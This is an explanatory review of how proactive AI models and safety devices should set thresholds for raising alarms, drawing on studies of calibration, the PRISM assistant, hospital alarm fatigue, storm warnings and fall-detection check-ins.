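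Whether 1.3% is enough depends on the stakes. Shah and Sunshine calculate from Seattle-area survival rates that having a witness for six cardiac arrests that would otherwise go unwitnessed would save about one life. If a call from the watch helped as much as a witness does, each life saved would come with roughly 470 false calls. That may be worthwhile if a false call takes a few minutes of a call handler's time, but much less so if each one sends out an ambulance. Treating the watch as equal to a witness is also generous, because a witness can start resuscitation at once.

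Devices in use also give many false alarms, even among people at high risk. According to *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom*, only about 15% of alerts from seizure detectors such as the Embrace2 wristband are for real seizures. Brushing teeth, cycling and preparing food can set them off.

### Why minutes are not independent

These averages hold however the false alarms are spread over the year, but one minute's result is not independent of the next. A washing machine that sounds like a struggle in one minute will probably sound like one in the next, so a second alarm adds little evidence. Requiring an alarm in two successive minutes would cut the 526 false alarms a year to about one every two years only if minutes were independent.

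How much it helps to require a second detection depends on the sound. In Chan and colleagues' bedroom recordings, requiring a second gasp removed nearly all the false detections, which is close to what we would expect if false detections were independent. The requirement would probably remove fewer of the false detections caused by a television drama, since these are less likely to be independent.

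False alarms also cluster by time of day. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* analysed 2,876 alarms from 65 children who used a night-time seizure monitor. Of the false alarms, 30% came between 6 and 9 a.m., although those hours made up only 21% of the monitored period, probably because the children were waking up and moving. The researchers suggest varying the detection threshold with the time or with whether the child is awake. An assistant could get the same effect with a fixed threshold by including the time in its estimate of p, so that the same movement gives a lower probability of a seizure at 7 a.m. than at 2 a.m.

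### Fixed alarm budgets

Some engineers avoid estimating B and C by using the Neyman–Pearson approach, in which they set a limit on the false-alarm rate and then detect as many real dangers as possible within it. Xu and Sankar did this for their system that listens for cars behind blind corners. They chose the lowest threshold that kept false alarms within the limit on one set of recordings, then tested it on others.

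Limiting false detections to 1%, 2% and 5% of sound windows led to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour. The system processes sound in steps of a tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour, so even a 1% limit allows 360 false detections an hour. There were fewer alarms than that probably because neighbouring false detections merged into one. A designer should therefore set a limit on false alarms per hour or per user-year, which users can understand, and calculate the limit per decision from it. For an assistant that decides once a minute, allowing one false alarm a month means a limit of about 0.002% per decision.

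The hourly figures are also very uncertain. The recordings without a hidden car lasted about six minutes (0.103 hours), so the rate of 58 false alarms per hour is based on six alarms. For the 2% limit, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19 to 214 false alarms per hour. Six minutes of audio can show that a system raises too many false alarms, but showing that it raises fewer than one a month would take many months of recordings.

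A budget can also fail when conditions change. Thresholds set at four junctions worked almost as well at a fifth, as long as the part of the system that recognises vehicle sounds stayed the same. But with the 2% limit, the system detected only 29% of hidden vehicles when the car carrying the microphones was moving, compared with 88% when it was stationary.

An assistant can meet any limit on alarms by staying silent. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a silent assistant would also score well on accuracy, because silence is nearly always the right output, and recommends reporting both false interventions per hour and the share of real needs detected. In *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), two models trained to speak up unasked still missed 79% and 100% of the moments that called for an accident warning.

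An alarm budget doesn't remove the need to weigh help against false alarms either, because every budget implies a ratio of B to C. For a user who has one dangerous fall a year, the evidence in a given minute must be about 33,000 times as likely with a fall as without one to reach a threshold of 5.9%. For a user who has ten, 3,300 times is enough. If a manufacturer gives both users the same alarm budget, it values help for the frailer user less relative to false alarms, perhaps without noticing. A budget is still useful as an upper limit, particularly because people respond less to alarms after many false ones.

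### Calibration

The cost rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often danger is actually present. When an assistant puts the probability of danger at 10%, danger should be present about one time in ten. Many models produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated.

One common correction, temperature scaling, converts the score to log-odds and divides the result by a constant. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) fitted a constant of about 3.27 for software that offers suggestions without being asked. This turns a raw score of 99% into 80% and 1% into 20%, while 50% stays at 50%. The software used a threshold of 50%, so the correction by itself would change none of its decisions. With an emergency threshold of 5.9%, however, the correction would move an event scored at 1% from below the threshold to well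 above it.

The exact threshold also mattered little for those suggestions. Even choosing the best one after seeing the test results improved the F1 score by at most 1.5 points. That is reassuring for low-stakes offers of help, but we can infer little from it about dangers for which B is a hundred times C.

Researchers often summarise calibration as expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Xu and Sankar reduced this error from 0.167 to 0.034 by mapping raw scores to the frequencies seen in other recordings. But about half of their recordings contained a hidden vehicle. If only one moment in 1,000 were dangerous, evidence that justified a probability of 50% in their test would justify only 0.1%. An assistant calibrated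 on a collection of emergencies would exaggerate danger in an ordinary home for the same reason.

Calibration error is also a weak measure for rare events. In the once-a-minute example, an assistant that always put the probability of a dangerous fall at zero would miss every fall, yet its calibration error would be only about two in a million. The probabilities most need to be accurate near the threshold, where there may be only a handful of real cases to check them against.

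### PRISM and the slow second look

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a cost-based threshold into an assistant that offers help with coding, writing and daily life. PRISM estimates two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept it. In their derivation, intervening costs C if the user rejects the offer, and silence costs B if the user needed help and would have accepted it. PRISM should therefore intervene when

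acceptance ≥ C / (C + need × B)

When B equals C, the probability of acceptance must be at least 53% if the probability of need is 90%, and at least 91% if the probability of need is 10%.

A fast model makes the first estimate. If the acceptance probability is within 0.1 of the threshold, the system runs a slower reasoning step before deciding, which happened in about 11% of cases. This saves computing power for cases where more reasoning could change the decision. Using the slower step selectively raised F1 from 83.09% to 88.15%, while the 95th-percentile response time rose only from 176 to 196 milliseconds. Using it every time took 312 milliseconds and scored 86.79%. The slightly lower score is surprising, but it may be due to chance because there were only 233 test clips.

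In the main comparison, PRISM had an F1 score of 86.61%, compared with 83.28% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that taught it, and 66.47% for an earlier proactive assistant. Fu and colleagues also report a "false-alarm rate" of 22.94%, which is the share of interventions that were unwanted, not the number of interruptions per hour. Three language models judged most of the results, and their majority verdict agreed with that of seven volunteers on 89.1% of a sample of events.

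One experiment seems to count against deriving thresholds from costs. With the underlying model, which had no special training or calibration, a fixed threshold of 50% had an F1 score of 80.74%. A threshold that varied with need scored 70.29%, and one based on costs alone scored 46.83% and missed over 60% of the opportunities to help. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to poor calibration. This is plausible, because an error in the estimated probability of need shifts a threshold calculated from it but not a fixed one.

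However, the experiment may not have tested the derived rule. The paper's appendix inverts the fraction when it rewrites the rule in terms of odds, and the code uses the inverted form by default. With B equal to C and a 10% probability of need, the inverted rule requires an acceptance probability of only 9%, not 91%, so the assistant interrupts most readily when the user is least likely to need help. According to a footnote, all reported results use this version, though the footnote may refer only to one summary measure. Until someone repeats the tests with the correct formula, the results are weak evidence for or against cost-derived thresholds. The case for calibration doesn't depend on these results, since it follows from the rule itself.

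### Why likely acceptance is a poor test in emergencies

For a coding assistant, it makes sense to ask whether the user would accept help, since an unwanted suggestion has little value even if it is correct. In an emergency, the same test can fail badly. An unconscious person can't accept help, so if PRISM correctly estimated the chance of acceptance at zero, it would stay silent however high it set B, because its threshold is always above zero. A person whose attacker is in the room may say that everything is fine, and someone who is suicidal may refuse help that they are later glad of.

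Training would make this worse, because Fu and colleagues count an intervention as correct only if the user both needs help and would accept it. Silence towards a victim too frightened to accept help would therefore count as a success. Their results also suggest that need is the more useful signal, since PRISM scored 81.72% with need alone and 63.19% with acceptance alone. They call for hard safety constraints so that the gate can't suppress critical security warnings.

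Google's watch treats the lack of a response as a reason to call for help. According to Shah and Sunshine, the wearer can cancel the call by tapping a button or moving the arm deliberately, and a person without a pulse can do neither. The same check would not work for an assault, because an attacker could force the victim to cancel the call.

Consent still matters, but an assistant should get it in advance. Van den Beuken, van Schuppen and colleagues surveyed 1,005 smartwatch owners and 1,344 patients at risk of cardiac arrest in the Netherlands for *Investigating Users’ Attitudes Toward Automated Smartwatch Cardiac Arrest Detection* (2024). About three quarters of each group said they would use automatic detection. Among those who would not or were unsure, the most common reason in both groups was not wanting to be resuscitated. For these people, B may be zero or negative. The assistant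 can't ask someone whose heart has stopped, so it has to know their wishes beforehand. Yang and colleagues note that inferring that someone needs help is not the same as having permission to act.

### When to wait for more evidence

An assistant that is unsure can often wait a few seconds for a groan, footsteps or an answer. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) defines the expected cost of delayed action for email notifications as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. The software it describes should interrupt the user when the benefit of reading a message now, rather than at the next inbox check, outweighs the disruption.

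The same comparison applies to a fall. B depends on how soon somebody would otherwise find the person. A partner in the next room may do so within a minute, but if the next visitor is a daughter who comes once a week, it may take days.

A simple model shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a short wait reveals a share s of false alarms to be false, and costs D if the danger is real. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Waiting, and then acting unless there is an all-clear, has an expected loss of (1 − p)(1 − s)C + pD. Waiting is better than acting at once when

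p < sC / (sC + D)

If p is very low, it is better not to respond at all. Waiting is better than silence when

p > (1 − s)C / ((1 − s)C + B − D)

Doctors face the same choice when they can order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds. The doctor gives no treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both thresholds depend on the test's accuracy and the costs.

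The watch is a rough example. In one of the studies that Shah and Sunshine describe, wearers cancelled 15 of the 16 alerts they received, so s is about 94%. Chances of survival fall by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation, so the watch's 35-second wait loses about 5% of the benefit. Suppose B is 100 times C. Without a check-in, the watch should call when p exceeds 1%. With a check-in, it should start one when p exceeds about 0.07% and skip it only when p exceeds 16%. The check-in lets the watch respond to events that are 15 times less likely to be real, and the wait is worthwhile in most cases.

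Waiting is a bad idea when the harm is seconds away. With the three seconds' notice typical of PaSBench-Video, even a short wait could make a warning useless. Getting a second opinion from a large model can take longer than that. In tests by Yang and colleagues, three leading commercial models took an average of about 15 to 20 seconds to begin a response, including network delays.

Another assumption in the model is that real danger never produces an all-clear, but an assault can produce one. Waiting may then delay help by several minutes and bring only misleading evidence. After an ambiguous remark about suicide, by contrast, the assistant will often learn a lot from a few more minutes of conversation, with little risk unless the person is about to act.

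### Who should choose B and C

Medicine has no agreed method for setting these values, so an assistant's designers can't expect to look up the correct numbers. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that treatment thresholds vary with how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh risks and benefits, and that several attempts to quantify them have not led to a consensus.

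Users have the best claim to choose B, since mostly their own safety is at stake and the Dutch survey shows how much their wishes differ. Horvitz let users of LookOut set either the utilities or the thresholds directly. Few people could choose between thresholds of 3% and 6%, but many could say how many needless phone calls to their daughter they would accept for each real emergency. If they would accept 20, B is 20 times C and the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

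Survey questions should present the threshold as a trade-off between detection and false alarms. According to *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy*, patients in surveys want devices to detect more than 90% of seizures. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many more false alarms they would accept to raise detection from 80% to 90%.

Users should not set C alone, because much of it falls on others. A needless question mainly bothers the user, so the user can freely set the threshold for questions. The daughter should have a say in how readily the assistant phones her at night. For calls to an ambulance or the police, the emergency services should be able to set a minimum threshold, since a needless call may delay help for a stranger. In practice, manufacturers will choose the defaults, and fear of liability may lead them to count the cost of a lawsuit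 as if it were harm to the user. They should at least publish the ratio of B to C behind each default, so that users and emergency services can dispute it.

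## How people respond to repeated alarms

The threshold rule assumes that somebody acts on every alarm, but people answer some late and ignore others, particularly after many alarms that needed no action. This slower or weaker response is called alarm fatigue. Dismissing, cancelling or switching off an alarm is called overriding it, and people sometimes have a good reason to do so. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, laboratories and storm warnings, and very little from homes.

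### Bedside monitors

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced over 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

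Drew and colleagues also describe a death that the press reported in 2010. A monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how the number of alarms affects nurses' responses by filming 36 nurses and 40 patients in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward.

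The researchers then studied 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
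|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward the median hardly changed, but after 80 or more alarms, a quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer. An average would not show these long delays, which are the most likely to harm a patient.

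These results fit alarm fatigue but don't prove it. The sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or for how ill the children were. Nurses may also have learned, correctly, that a particular child's monitor went off whenever the child kicked. Bonafide and colleagues classed alarms as potentially critical by type alone, and most alarms of those types needed no action. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a later video study of 38 nurses and 100 children, in which only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable and the median response time was 10.4 minutes.

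When alarms become more frequent, emergency department staff still seem to respond quickly to the ones they consider most serious. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and milder ones in 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that an extra 50 alarms an hour would add about 0.4 seconds to the time for severe alarms and 10 seconds to the time for milder ones. However, staff can confirm an alarm without treating the patient, and the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were true.

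### Drug alerts and justified overrides

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software can warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

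A high override rate may mean that doctors ignore good advice or that the software gives bad advice. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, and in most of them pharmacists or physicians had judged whether the overrides were justified. Between 63% and 100% of allergy alert overrides were justified. For drug interaction alerts, the share ranged from 0% to 95%, so a hospital that knew only its override rate could not tell whether it had a safety problem. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

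Unjustified overrides can harm patients. Poly and colleagues list five studies that linked them to more adverse drug events. But it is less clear that the alerts themselves do much good. The review *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight controlled studies from 1990 to 2024 and describes the effect on patients as unproven.

Doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts from a system with a much narrower purpose. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 37% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only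 about 4% when the patient had not. Many overrides therefore look like judgements about the patient, though having tolerated a drug once doesn't prove that it is safe.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to an alarm system in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. A user who goes to the kitchen because the speaker reports a smoke alarm is complying. A daughter who stops phoning her parent every evening because she expects the assistant to tell her about a fall is relying on it.

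In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

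One group of students had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

Students detected failures less well with an alarm that gave many false alarms than with one that missed failures or with no alarm at all. They scored 2.04 on d′, a measure of how well someone distinguishes failures from normal readings, compared with 2.61 for the group whose alarm missed failures and 3.03 for the group with no alarm. The false-alarm group also controlled the joystick less well than the group with a perfect alarm, even before any alarm had sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, because the students kept checking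 a gauge that they could safely have left to the alarm.

A simpler explanation may be that this alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so students had good reason to get ready to check the gauge before it sounded. A household assistant would be silent almost all the time. The students also coped well with both kinds of error. They responded to 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones, and those whose alarm missed failures caught about 95% of the missed failures themselves. They could do this because the gauge was in front of them, whereas a daughter across town cannot see the kitchen floor.

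### The cry-wolf effect in storm warnings

The cry-wolf effect is when people comply less with warnings after false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) studied it with a game in which students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. The researchers varied how likely frost had to be before a computer advised salting.

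With a threshold of 10%, the computer advised salting on 56 of 60 nights. It missed no frost, but 68% of its warnings were false. With a threshold of 40%, it warned on only 15 nights and missed 11 of the 18 frosts, and 53% of its warnings were still false. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, which is the cry-wolf effect. But the students followed the advice most closely at thresholds of 20% and 30%, and made worse decisions at 40% than at 30%. Raising a threshold to increase trust can therefore lead to worse decisions if it causes too many misses.

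Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a similar experiment online with members of the British public, who could pay for protection against possible extreme weather over ten seasons. People who had seen many false alarms paid less only when there was a warning, while those who had seen many misses paid more with or without one. This is the reverse of the pattern Dixon and colleagues found, in which false alarms affected both responses. Perhaps people conclude from a costly miss that the danger is common, and so also take warnings more seriously. All these effects were small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast.

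Evidence from real storms is mixed. In one five-year period, 74% of US tornado warnings were false alarms. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes cause more deaths and injuries in regions where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues list the paper among the studies that found a cry-wolf effect. Casualties are a better measure than what people say they would do, but regions also differ in other ways that could affect casualties. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter.

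One reason may be that people don't know how often the warnings are wrong. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, residents' estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to their county's actual rate, and residents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Research on flood warnings also found no link between actual and perceived false alarm rates, but people who thought those warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate. Users are present for most of a home assistant's false alarms, so the actual rate would probably affect their trust more than it does with tornado warnings.

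### Why air-traffic controllers kept responding

Air-traffic control provides the clearest evidence against the idea that false alarms make people ignore true ones. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close more often.

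The share of useless alerts may be even higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route air traffic control were nuisances. These estimates are based partly on how often controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers were right to ignore the other alerts.

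The main difference from hospitals is probably that controllers are already watching the aircraft. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert came. A controller can check an alert with a glance at the radar, while a nurse may have to leave one patient to check on another. A false conflict alert may also seem reasonable if two aircraft really were heading towards each other, and people tend to tolerate false alarms better when they can see the cause. However, the study compared facilities, so it would not have detected a small loss of vigilance at all of them.

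An assistant that warns someone in the kitchen about a smoking pan is in a similar position, because the user can look at the pan. An assistant that phones a relative at night is closer to the hospital monitor.

### Adding the response to the threshold

Let r be the probability that someone acts on an alarm when the danger is real. The alarm then averts an average harm of rB, and the assistant should intervene when

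p > C / (rB + C)

With B = 100 and C = 1, an alarm is worth the disturbance if the probability of danger is above about 1% when people respond to every alarm, or about 9% when they respond to one in ten. This threshold rises as people respond less often.

In this formula, C comes entirely from the alarm itself, such as waking the user. Some of C may instead come from responding, such as walking to the kitchen to check, and a user who ignores the alarm avoids that part. If half of C comes from the noise and half from the walk, the threshold at r = 0.1 is about 5%. If all of C comes from the walk, the threshold stays at 1%, because ignoring alarms reduces C and the expected benefit by the same proportion.

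Even when people override 80–90% of alarms, r can be higher than 0.1–0.2, because it counts only the alarms for real danger. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, of which prescribers accepted 40%. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If that sample is typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about 19% of all alerts. If every accepted alert was also warranted, they heeded 40 of every 59 warranted alerts, so r was about 0.68. This is a rough estimate, partly because the sample came from the 62 prescribers with the most overrides, but it is well above the 40% acceptance rate.

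The threshold also affects r, the share of alarms people respond to, because people notice how often alarms are true. In some laboratory experiments, this share roughly matched the share of alarms that were true, a pattern called probability matching. Suppose a sensitive detector raises an alarm for 90 of 100 falls and 15% of its alarms are true. People who match probabilities would respond to about 14 of the falls. If a stricter setting detected only 60 falls but half of its alarms were true, they would respond to 30, so the less sensitive detector would get help to about twice as many people.

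Few people at home would match probabilities so exactly, and Dixon's students did much better because they could check the gauge. But when alarms are hard to check, a manufacturer that tests only the detector could easily choose the wrong setting. It also has to measure how people respond at each setting over months of use.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Raising fewer alarms does not always lead people to accept a larger share of them. The 2024 meta-analysis of drug-interaction alerts found a 90% override rate even after hospitals had adjusted their software to produce far fewer alerts. Doctors still saved time because they had fewer alerts to dismiss. The painkiller alerts had a much lower override rate, which suggests that it helps to warn only about specific patients at known risk. But no experiment compared them with a broader alert, so the difference may have other causes.

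A short delay would remove many alarms that stop on their own. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced these short alarms but made every longer one 30 seconds late. The short alarms were not necessarily harmless, and the study did not test how a delay would affect the babies. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for some alarms, such as those for brief changes in the heart signal.

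Drew and colleagues also recommend prompting staff to adjust alarm limits to each patient. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* tested a reminder tool for nurses, who then adjusted limits more often than a control group. Their repeated alarms also fell and their response times improved, but the researchers did not compare these changes with the control group. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. They still silenced, ignored or answered late more than half of the alarms after receiving it.

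Other training has achieved less. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a before-and-after study of two intensive-care units, found that mean response times rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in one unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 in the other. The analysis left out responses slower than 20 seconds, the ones a remedy for alarm fatigue most needs to prevent. Newton and colleagues (2026) recommend letting individual clinicians customise their alerts, because they differ in what tires them and what they need to know. A home assistant could customise alerts more easily than a hospital, since it serves only one household.

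Graded alarms indicate how likely or how serious the danger is. In a test of aids for detecting conflicts between aircraft, Colcombe found that adding a level for likelihood did not make up for the harm done by a lower alert threshold. Participants still did worse at their other tasks, and spoken alerts and alert tones distracted them especially quickly. Levels of severity seem to have worked better in the Swedish emergency departments, where staff answered severe alarms faster, probably partly because those alarms signaled something staff already feared, such as a stopped heart.

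Stating the probability of danger has worked better in experiments. In the road-salting game, students who saw the chance of frost alongside the advice trusted the forecasts more, followed the advice more closely and made better decisions than students who saw only the advice. In another version of the game, some students read how the computer calculated its threshold and others read why following the advice would give better results in the long run. Neither group trusted the advice significantly more, or made significantly better decisions overall, than students who got no explanation.

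An assistant could tell the daughter, "I heard a thud, and there is about a one in ten chance that your mother has fallen." She would then expect most such calls to be false and might be less inclined to dismiss the next one. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If she found that only one call in 100 was true, she would soon stop believing the number. The approach is also untested on people who have just woken up.

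### One person at home

Nurses hear far more alarms than a household would. When an intensive-care bed produces 187 audible alarms a day, the sound becomes background noise. Five needless questions a year from an assistant would not have that effect, but even a few false alarms may be enough for people to stop trusting it. In the online weather experiment, nine simulated seasons were enough to change how much people paid for protection.

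The closest real example is an emergency siren in Carnation, Washington. After several false alarms, one resident told the magazine Nautilus that she would now try to find out whether the danger was real before leaving, although she thought waiting was probably wrong. Another resident drove to the evacuation site each time. These are only two people, but they show that neighbours can respond quite differently to the same false alarms, so an average value of r may be a poor guide to any one household.

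*Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review, reports that more than half of nurses silence or disable alarms, even though they have a professional duty to respond and colleagues who may notice if they don't. A patient whose monitor has been silenced still has staff nearby, but someone who lives alone and unplugs an assistant may have no other way to get help after a fall.

Home users usually know whether they have fallen, so they can dismiss a false alarm at once and with good reason. A high rate of dismissals would therefore be less worrying at home than on a hospital ward. A relative who gets the call cannot check so easily and may also have a job and children to look after, so the hospital findings probably apply better to relatives than to users.

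Overreliance on alarms may be a bigger problem at home than in the laboratory. The students in Dixon's study saw the result of every trial and soon learned how often their alarm missed a failure. A family may use an assistant for years without a serious fall and take its silence as proof that it works. If a daughter then stops her evening calls, a missed fall could leave her parent on the floor for longer than if the family had never bought the device.

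The threshold should also take into account that a false alarm may lead the user to unplug the assistant for good. Suppose the assistant would avert an average of 20 units of harm a year for another five years, or 100 units in all. If each false alarm carries a 2% chance that the user unplugs it, the expected harm from a false alarm increases by 2 units. With B = 100 and C = 1, the total expected harm is 3, and the threshold rises from about 1% to 2.9%.

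For a frail user who falls ten times as often, the assistant would prevent 1,000 units of harm. The same 2% chance of the user unplugging it would then add 20 units to the expected harm of a false alarm and raise the threshold for intervening to about 17%. The assistant should still intervene more readily for the frail user, because the same thud is about ten times as likely to be a fall and the threshold is only about six times as high. But the gap between the two users is much smaller than the tenfold difference in their risk of falling, because the frail user would lose more by unplugging the assistant.

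## Asking the user first, and what to do when the user refuses

Checking with the user first can reveal a false alarm without disturbing anyone else. Wearers of Google's loss-of-pulse watch cancelled nearly all of its false alarms this way. But a check-in works only if the user can answer and the answer is reliable. Some users will refuse help, and the assistant must then either accept the refusal or override it.

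### How a check-in works

*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a check-in by a robot dog that keeps older people company and raises the alarm in an emergency. The check-in starts when a camera or microphone detects any one of four signs: a rapid drop of the person's body, five seconds of lying down, five seconds with closed eyes, or a phrase such as "I fell". The robot stops moving, raises its body slightly, changes a light to yellow and asks, "Are you okay?"

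The user normally has 60 seconds to answer. The limit drops to 40 seconds if the camera detects a fall and then closed eyes, and to 20 seconds if it detects a fall and then the person lying down. New evidence can only bring the deadline forward. The deadline stands even if the camera no longer detects the evidence, so a person who falls and then rolls out of view still gets help.

The check-in ends if the user says "okay" or presses a button. If the user says "help" or doesn't respond, the robot sounds an alarm and alerts other devices in the home. It can also alert chosen contacts by email or text. Stopping the alarm takes two "reset" commands within ten seconds, so one stray word can't cancel it.

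After a person says "okay", the robot ignores whichever sign it had already detected (lying down or closed eyes) until they get up or open their eyes. Without this rule, it would keep questioning someone resting on a sofa. But the rule could harm a person who falls, says "okay" out of embarrassment and then finds they can't get up. The robot would not ask again unless it detected something new, such as the words "I cannot get up". Repeating the question after ten minutes would help, especially if the robot could tell whether the person was on the floor or on a sofa.

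Meng and colleagues tested the decision rules in 105 automated trials, which fed prepared signals to the software, and 25 physical trials, in which one researcher acted out falls and rests in front of a fixed camera. The timing worked as designed. For example, when the researcher fell and stayed down, the alarm came about 27 seconds after the camera detected the fall. The team demonstrated the spoken commands on video but did not include them in the logged trials, and no older person took part. The trials therefore don't show how often the robot would ask needlessly, or whether a frightened person on the floor could answer in time.

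Watches already on sale use similar countdowns. The table compares them with the robot, using the manufacturers' support pages.

| Device and danger | Steps before the alarm or call | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple watch, hard fall | Alert at once; after about a minute without movement, a 30-second countdown | Tapping a button; movement before the countdown |
| Google watch, hard fall | About 30 seconds' wait, then a question and 60 seconds to respond | Tapping "I'm OK" |
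| Google watch, car crash | 60-second countdown | Tapping "I'm OK" |
| Google watch, lost pulse | Vibration for about 15 seconds, then a loud sound and a countdown | Movement, a pulse or a tap |
| Robot of Meng and colleagues | Question, then 20–60 seconds | "Okay" or a button |

If a person lies still after a fall, both companies' watches call the emergency services after about a minute and a half. They differ more when the person moves. Apple says that if its watch detects movement, it waits for the wearer to respond and does not call automatically. This prevents calls for people who have got up, but someone with a broken hip who is still moving their arms has to ask for help. Most people in that position could do so by dragging a slider on the watch, though someone confused by a stroke might not manage it.

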